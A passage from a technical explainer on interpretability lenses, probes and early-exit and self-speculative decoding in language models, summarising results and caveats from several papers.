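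The lens was also trained differently, on only about 8,000 prompts and to minimise the squared error in the last hidden state, as the linear shortcut does. On average, it was slightly worse than the logit lens at finding the answers in the base Llama model. The 13 remaining gaps therefore show that rescaling and shifting individual coordinates isn't enough, but they don't rule out that rotating or mixing them would be.

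A full tuned lens trained on the same unsteered prompts might not settle the question either, because it would learn to reproduce the model's output, which usually lacked the capital. A better test would apply a full lens to steered hidden states at the position where the model is about to answer.

Nadaf also trained small neural networks to predict the correct answers from the hidden states. These closed five of the ten gaps in the main count. In the capital example, the network's top ten included the answer 39.6% of the time at layer 2, compared with 12.5% for a control trained on randomly reassigned capitals. This suggests that the early layers contain something relevant to the answer. But the network was tested on countries absent from training, and few countries share a capital, so it had little chance to learn most of the required names. Some of its score may come from first tokens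 that several capitals share, such as "San".

### Whether the model uses what a lens reads

A lens might also read information in a hidden state that does not affect the model's answer. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this with a method called causal basis extraction. It finds the directions in the hidden state that most influence the lens's output, then checks whether they also influence the model's output.

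To erase a direction, the method replaces the hidden state's component along it with the average component over many texts. If the direction is the first coordinate and its average is 2, the state (3, 5) becomes (2, 5). Setting the component to zero instead could damage the output and make an uninformative direction look important. For example, a coordinate that always lies between 9.9 and 10.1 carries little information about the text, but changing it to zero would give the later layers a state unlike any that occurred in training.

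The influence of a direction v on the lens is the average change that erasing it causes:

influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased))

The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. It then erases each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs.

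At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Every direction that strongly affected the lens also affected the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. This is expected because the experiment erased each direction at every position in the text, and the model's later layers can attend to other positions, while the lens uses only one.

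This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't depend mainly on information irrelevant to the model. But the correlation may overstate how specific the match is, because erasing a direction along which hidden states vary widely is likely to change almost anything computed from them. Testing other directions with the same amount of variation would show how much of the 0.89 comes from this effect.

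Two outputs can also change by the same amount in different ways. Erasing a direction might make the lens favor "dog" and the model favor "cat". Belrose and colleagues therefore measured stimulus-response alignment, which compares the change in the lens's prediction (the stimulus) with the change in the model's output (the response):

alignment = Σ w·s·r / √(Σ w·s² × Σ w·r²)

For each token, s is the change in its log probability under the lens and r is the change under the model, each measured relative to its weighted average over all tokens. The weight w is the token's probability in the model's original output, so unlikely tokens have little effect. A value of 1 means the two predictions changed in the same proportions, and a negative value means they changed in opposing directions.

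Suppose the model originally gave "dog" 50% and "cat" and "the" 25% each. An intervention doubles the odds of "dog" against both other words in the lens's prediction, but in the model's output it doubles the odds of both "dog" and "cat" against "the". The alignment is 0.58 because the two changes match for "dog" against "the" but differ for "cat".

Belrose and colleagues tested the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced a hidden state's components along these directions with those from a randomly chosen text, one position at a time. Alignment was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The lens's readings are therefore more informative about how the model will respond at later layers, where less computation remains.

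### Readable information the model may not use

The match that Belrose and colleagues found with their lens can't be assumed for other methods of reading hidden states. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether statements are true. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits a hidden state into many features, and ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by the model's sensitivity to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

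Erasing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and erasing 54 changed it for 27%. Erasing features important only to the probe changed about 6% of answers, and erasing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the test on five samples of the data, the difference was smaller, with 10.5% of answers changed for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. They had chosen the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the model, so a larger effect from those features was expected. The result still shows that a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its importance for the answer.

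Information may therefore be present even when a reading finds nothing, and the model may not use the information that a reading does find. Testing for use requires an intervention such as the spider swap, but a failed intervention can also be ambiguous. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could read a model's estimate of its audience's expertise, but that steering along the probe's direction didn't change the model's behavior as predicted. The paper concludes that the model doesn't act on this information, but the model might use it in a form that the probe's direction doesn't capture.

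*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked for this problem by first steering hidden states at the position where the model gives its answer, where an effect should be easiest to see. The steering direction strongly affected a probe's reading of the answer, but the model's own answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

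## Text generation: stopping at an intermediate layer

Stopping at an intermediate layer to save time requires the right next token at nearly every step, because errors accumulate over a long text. How the model uses the information at that layer doesn't matter for this purpose. Unmodified models rarely meet this requirement. Of six models that Wei and colleagues tested on exam questions and school mathematics, none could skip more than about 7% of its layers without losing over five points of accuracy. With fitted lenses, models can stop early on far more tokens, but the errors can ruin a calculation. Early predictions are more useful as drafts that the full model checks.

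### Stopping one token at a time

Early exit repeats these steps for every new token:

1. Run the layers up to an exit layer.
2. Turn the hidden state into probabilities, either directly or through a fitted lens.
3. If the prediction passes a confidence test, output its top token and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, keep going.
4. Append the token to the text and start on the next one.

*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes three common tests for when to stop at an intermediate layer: the top token's probability exceeds a threshold, the entropy falls below a threshold, or the top token stays the same for several layers in a row. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared the top probability, the entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities, and found that these three measures worked about equally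 well. The threshold matters more, because it determines how many tokens are predicted early and how many of those predictions are wrong.

Each test of whether to stop requires multiplying by the whole unembedding. Kaplan calculated that one test, including a fitted lens, takes as much computation as 9.2 of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but only 2.4 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B. The two models have nearly the same vocabulary, but the larger one has much wider layers. *FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) reduces the computation by scoring the full vocabulary at one layer and only the best 30 or 80 candidates at later ones.

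### Missing keys and values

At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token. The keys help determine how much of each value later tokens take in. Programs store the keys and values to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. A token that stops at layer 16 of 32 has no keys or values for layers 17 to 32, so if the next token needs all 32 layers, attention in the upper half is missing the earlier token's keys and values.

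Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four remedies:

| Remedy | What the program does | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing | Saves the hidden state and runs the missing layers when a later token needs them | Gives back much of the saving |
| Decreasing depth | Never lets a token use more layers than the one before it | Hard tokens late in the text can't use the full model |
| State propagation | Feeds the saved hidden state to every skipped layer to compute its keys and values | The keys and values are only approximate |
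| Masking | Hides the token from the layers it skipped | Those layers miss part of the text |

CALM, an influential early-exit system from 2022, uses state propagation. Shan and colleagues tried this method in a Llama-2-7B chat model that they had retrained for early exit. They stopped each token at the first layer whose choice matched the final layer's, which simulates a perfect confidence test. Short translations were good, but long ones began to repeat themselves and never ended. The approximate keys and values probably caused this.

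Shen and Zou's own method avoids the gap by sending each token through copies of the layers it would have skipped, with their weights compressed to 4 bits. It needs no training and made four models 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. In Llama 3.1 8B, tokens ran through only about three of the original layers on average, but they still passed through compressed copies of the rest. This shows that a compressed version of the later layers is often good enough, not that layer 3 already holds the prediction. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.2% to 74.4% with Shen and Zou's method. Compressing the whole model in the same way was slightly faster but lowered accuracy to 69.8%.

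### How errors build up

If every token stops at the same layer, no later token needs keys and values from the skipped layers, so the only remaining problem is that some predicted tokens may be wrong. Kaplan tested this by fitting a lens to layer 12 of a 24-layer model. On text generated by the full model, roughly seven in ten of the lens's tokens were acceptable, meaning they were among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the final layer's distribution.

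When Kaplan took every token from the lens, the text stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Its perplexity under the full model was 178, compared with 1.70 for text that the full model wrote itself. The lens was at a disadvantage because it had been trained only on good text. Kaplan refitted it on 2,494 positions from the degenerate text, using the full model's choices as targets. This reduced perplexity to 16.0, but the text still lost coherence after about nine tokens, so the mismatch in training explains only part of the failure.

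Running the full model at fixed intervals, every second or fourth token, gave a perplexity of 14.4 with half the normal computation. With the same amount of computation, a confidence test lowered perplexity to 3.2. The test runs the full model on tokens predicted with low confidence, instead of choosing tokens regardless of difficulty.

### An oracle that knows the final output

A poor confidence test could miss good predictions in the middle layers, so Wei and colleagues simulated a program that is given the similarity between each layer's prediction and the final layer's. They tested models from the Llama 2, 3 and 4, Qwen2, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Mamba families on 100 prompts each from MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models generated the most probable token at each step, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens.

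The researchers compared each layer's logits, top ten tokens and hidden states with the final ones, using cosine similarity for the hidden states. They read the layers directly, without a fitted lens. In most models, cosine similarity was low in the early layers and rose gradually. It rose earlier and more smoothly in Llama2-7B than in Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, where most of the increase came near the end.

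For the main test, the researchers used an oracle, a procedure with access to information that a real program wouldn't have. At each step, the oracle runs all the layers, finds the earliest one whose logits are similar enough to the final logits, and outputs that layer's top token. Because every layer runs, no keys or values are missing, and any loss of accuracy comes from the output tokens alone. The researchers searched for the similarity threshold that would have skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%.

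| Model | MMLU accuracy, full and early | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full and early | GSM8K layers skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 41%, 38% | 4.69% | 21%, 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54%, 52% | 0.18% | 37%, 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76%, 73% | 0.32% | 85%, 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24%, 24% | 0% | 53%, 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41%, 39% | 0.10% | 54%, 51% | 0.62% |
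| GPT-OSS-20B | 74%, 69% | 7.26% | 61%, 57% | 4.48% |

The 4.69% saving for Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, is 1.5 layers per token. Llama3-8B's 0.18% is about one layer for every 17 tokens. Even these savings rely on a lenient accuracy limit, because it is set in percentage points. Llama2-7B's four-point drop on GSM8K was almost a fifth of its correct answers. Each dataset had 100 prompts, so one point is one question. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is no better than guessing among four options, so that result is weak evidence about whether early layers can answer correctly.

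### Why the oracle is not an upper bound

Wei and colleagues present these savings as an upper limit for early exit, but a different oracle gives much larger ones. Shan and colleagues looked for the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's, again without a fitted lens. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, that was about layer 21 of 32 on average. Stopping at the first matching layer for each token would skip roughly a third of the layers without changing the output, compared with 2.13% for Wei and colleagues' oracle on the base model.

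No real program could save that much either, because some early matches are lucky guesses, and a confidence test can't reliably identify which guesses will be right. When Shan and colleagues tried the three common tests on an unmodified RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the tests stopped the model so far from the ideal layer that they seemed to offer no real speedup. An unmodified Llama 2 became slightly faster.

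The gap between the oracles may also come from the use of cosine similarity. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can greatly change the cosine similarity. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −2) give identical predictions, yet their cosine similarity is −0.2. Conversely, (12, 10, 10) and (10, 12, 10) have a similarity of 0.99, although each assigns a 79% probability to a different token.

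Logit similarity and the overlap of the top ten tokens disagreed in Qwen2-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Wei and colleagues attribute Qwen2-7B's low logit similarity to a late adjustment of the probabilities and GPT-OSS-20B's high similarity to early calibration. A shift shared by all the logits could also produce either pattern. Subtracting the average logit at each layer before comparing would test for such a shift.

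The conclusion that a program gains little by reading newer models' intermediate layers directly doesn't depend on cosine similarity. Hu and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-32B, the top five tokens began to overlap substantially with the final layer's top five only around layer 60 of 64.

Shan and colleagues' oracle also gave the opposite order of word types to the one Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens. When Llama 2 translated German into English, nouns first matched the final output near layer 20 on average, determiners near layer 26 and punctuation near layer 27. The reading method may explain the difference, since the logit lens mostly predicts rare tokens at early layers and seldom words like "the". The translation task may also contribute, because the source text largely determines the content words.

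### The adaptability score

Wei and colleagues also summarize each model in a single early-exit adaptability score. For layer l of L, they calculate

A(l) = s^α · ((L − l)/L)^(1−α)

where s is the similarity to the final layer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and (L − l)/L is the share of layers skipped. The weight α determines how much similarity counts compared with savings. The model's score is the average of A(l) over all layers except the last.

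The paper doesn't state the value of α and describes the rescaling only as linear. The natural choice is s = (1 + cosine similarity)/2. With this scaling and α = 0.5, stopping at layer 24 of a 32-layer model skips 0.25 of the layers, and if that layer's similarity to the output is 0.6, s is 0.8 and the score is √(0.8 × 0.25), or 0.45. Layer 8 with a similarity of zero would score √(0.5 × 0.75), or 0.61. The formula therefore ranks layer 8 higher, even though layer 24 is more similar to the output.

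A 32-layer model whose layers all had zero similarity would score 0.47 with α = 0.5, and between 0.47 and 0.50 with any other α. Of the 19 models that Wei and colleagues list, 11 score below 0.47, including Llama3-8B at 0.46. Llama2-7B, the paper's example of an older model suited to early exit, scores only 0.52.

Ranking the six models in the oracle test by score gives the same order as ranking them by the share of layers they skipped on GSM8K. Some agreement is inevitable because the score and the oracle both use logit similarity. The score is much less useful for estimating how many layers a model skips. Qwen3-8B scores 0.51, almost the same as Llama2-7B, but it skipped only 0.10% of its layers on MMLU and 0.62% on GSM8K, while Llama2-7B skipped 4.69% and 2.13% respectively.

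### Newer models, larger models and more training

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit works less well in newer generations of models, but their own scores don't show a general decline. Within the Llama family, scores fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.44 for Llama 3.3, then rose to 0.47 for Llama 4. In the Qwen family, they rose with every generation tested, from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, has the highest score, 0.59.

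GPT-OSS-20B is also an exception to the finding on architecture. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer. Wei and colleagues report that such models suit early exit less well than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They base this on one model of each type, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-8B. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state space model, did worst. State space models carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. But Mamba-Codestral-7B is also specialized for programming, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

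In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, larger models usually scored higher. The paper suggests that early exit remains promising for dense models with more than 20 billion parameters. But the oracle test included no dense models with more than 8 billion, so only the score supports this suggestion.

Wei and colleagues measured how similar each layer was to the final layer in checkpoints of Pythia-12B saved during pretraining. Early in training, similarity rose almost linearly from layer to layer. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose in the late layers. This is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison of model families, because the checkpoints share the same architecture and data.

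Training a model to follow instructions seems to have a similar effect. In Qwen3-4B, the logits of the instruction-tuned version approached their final values later than those of the base version. GPT-OSS-20B was also instruction-tuned but still scored highest, so instruction tuning can't be decisive by itself.

### AdaInfer: one decision per answer

AdaInfer skips more layers without changing the model, but it handles an easier task. In *Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed it for question-answering and classification tasks with one prediction per prompt. At each layer, it applies the unembedding, and a small trained classifier uses the top token's probability and its lead over the second token to decide whether to stop. Fan and colleagues haven't extended the method to generating longer text.

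AdaInfer skipped 17.8% of the layers on average in Llama 2 and OPT models, and up to 43% when judging film reviews. The paper reports an accuracy loss below 1%, but its results include larger drops. Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 92.7% on the film reviews and from 52.9% to 48.4% on SQuAD. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy with solved examples in the prompt fell by 1% to 25%, depending on the task.

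Skipping layers also doesn't save a proportional amount of time. On film reviews, Llama 2 7B used about 21 of its 32 layers but ran only 1.04 times as fast. Llama 2 13B used about 23 of its 40 layers and ran 1.30 times as fast.

### Fitted lenses and wrong sums

A fitted lens lets generation stop at an intermediate layer much more often than direct reading does. The linear shortcut saved more layers than direct reading in GPT-2 and BERT, and Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, found that maps with 97% fewer parameters still beat direct reading in the first half of three models. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Kaplan found that direct reading gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a fitted matrix with a constant vector reached 61% to 78%. Replacing the matrix and vector with a small neural network raised acceptance only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan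 concludes that the hidden state itself limits acceptance, but the network had largely memorized its training positions, so more data might have helped.

Kaplan then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B seven kinds of prompt and calibrated the confidence threshold for each so that 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. The model could take 96.4% of tokens from its middle layer on arithmetic word problems, 66.9% when extracting facts from short passages, 29.3% when writing Python and 21.8% when explaining everyday topics in English. The thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.98. As with SimExit, a setting that works for one task can be far too lax for another.

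On the same topics in Chinese, only 7.6% of tokens could stop early. Language doesn't consistently affect how many tokens can stop early, however, since in Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 9.8% for Chinese and 8.5% for English. The 7.6% figure might fit the finding that Llama-2's middle layers favor English, and Kaplan reports a language effect in all three models tested.

Arithmetic looks like the best case by this measure, but its answers can also be checked. Kaplan gave three models 60 new problems, with a fitted lens at the middle layer and two confidence thresholds:

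| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 correct | 10 correct (55% of tokens early) | 11 correct (46% early) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 correct | 12 correct (69% early) | 34 correct (57% early) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 correct | 28 correct (78% early) | 40 correct (74% early) |

One problem asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model answered 15. With early exit, the model wrote a plausible introduction, gave the distance as 1,000 miles and then began to repeat itself.

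An answer to such a problem has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five determine whether it is correct, so 97.5% of the tokens could be right even if all five were wrong. The acceptance measure is also lenient about digits, because several may be plausible at the same position. Raising the threshold to 0.85 helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a higher threshold doesn't reliably restore the lost accuracy. The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the loss, because it checked only the last three numbers in the text and would miss a correct answer followed by rambling.

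The time saved was modest by comparison. Kaplan estimated that, at a threshold of 0.85, Qwen2.5-7B would write solutions to arithmetic problems 1.38 times as fast. The measured speedup was 1.35 times on a laptop with 60% of tokens forced to stop early. In the accuracy test, the 0.85 threshold reduced Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 60 to 34.

### What retraining adds

CALM, LITE and LayerSkip all train the model so that its intermediate layers give better predictions. CALM also calibrates its confidence threshold statistically, but *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) notes that CALM's experiments used mostly small models. LITE (2023) trains the intermediate layers during instruction tuning.

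Without such training, a model's intermediate layers predict much worse. Xie and colleagues measured every layer of Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia text and found high entropy and perplexity in the early and middle layers. Training the models to predict the next token from several layers greatly lowered both, while the last layer stayed almost as good as before. LayerSkip's version of Llama3-8B also has a higher adaptability score than the original, 0.54 against 0.46.

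Shan and colleagues found that retraining makes the confidence test more reliable too. In an unmodified RoBERTa, confidence hardly changed over the early layers and then varied sharply in the deeper ones, which makes a fixed threshold hard to set. After retraining, confidence rose more gradually. However, retraining also lowered accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The full BERT model scored 70.0% before retraining, and the retrained version with ideal early exits scored 62.1%. In Llama 2, retraining made the errors from state propagation worse.

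Even retrained models need most of their layers. Xie and colleagues built their early-exit system, FlexEE, on LayerSkip's retrained models. On Wikipedia text, Llama2-7B used 22 of its 32 layers on average, and its perplexity rose from 5.32 to 6.42. On MMLU, it used about 21 layers and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. The system was at most 1.27 times as fast as the full model when all the weights fitted in fast memory. When half of them had to be loaded from slower memory, it was up to 3.16 times as fast, because skipping a layer also avoided loading it.

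### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Speculative decoding makes imperfect predictions useful by checking them with the full model. A faster model drafts several tokens one after another. The full model then processes all of them in a single pass, keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own prediction, and replaces that token with its own. In self-speculative decoding, the faster model is part of the full one, such as its early layers.

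If the program always picks the most probable token, the final text is the same as the full model's. Errors can't build up, because the program discards everything after the first mistake. The check also computes proper keys and values for the tokens it keeps. When a program generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so processing several tokens at once takes little more time than processing one.

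How much time this saves depends on how often the drafts are right. Suppose half the layers draft four tokens, each taking half the time of a full pass, and the check takes one full pass. Each round then takes as long as three full passes. If each draft token matches the full model with probability a, independently of the others, a round yields (1 − a⁵)/(1 − a) tokens on average, including the one that the full model adds.

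| Match rate | Tokens per round | Speed compared with the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 1.37 |

Lombardo and colleagues read predictions directly from the middle phase of newer models, and these matched the final token 3% to 10% of the time. Drafting from such layers would still produce the right text, but it would take nearly three times as long as running the full model.

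*LayerSkip* retrains the model to improve the match rate and reuses the early layers' computation for the check. It was up to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary decoding when summarizing news, 1.82 times when writing code and 2.0 times when converting requests into structured commands.

*AdaDecode* (2025) keeps the original model frozen and trains new output heads for selected intermediate layers, because the original head mostly gives low probabilities at those layers to the tokens the full model generates. It then computes the remaining layers for several tokens predicted early in parallel.

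An alternative to drafting with early layers is to draft with a copy of the full model whose weights are compressed to 4 bits. Kaplan cites speedups of roughly two times for this method on single-user hardware. The copy keeps all the layers, so it doesn't depend on an intermediate layer producing usable predictions.
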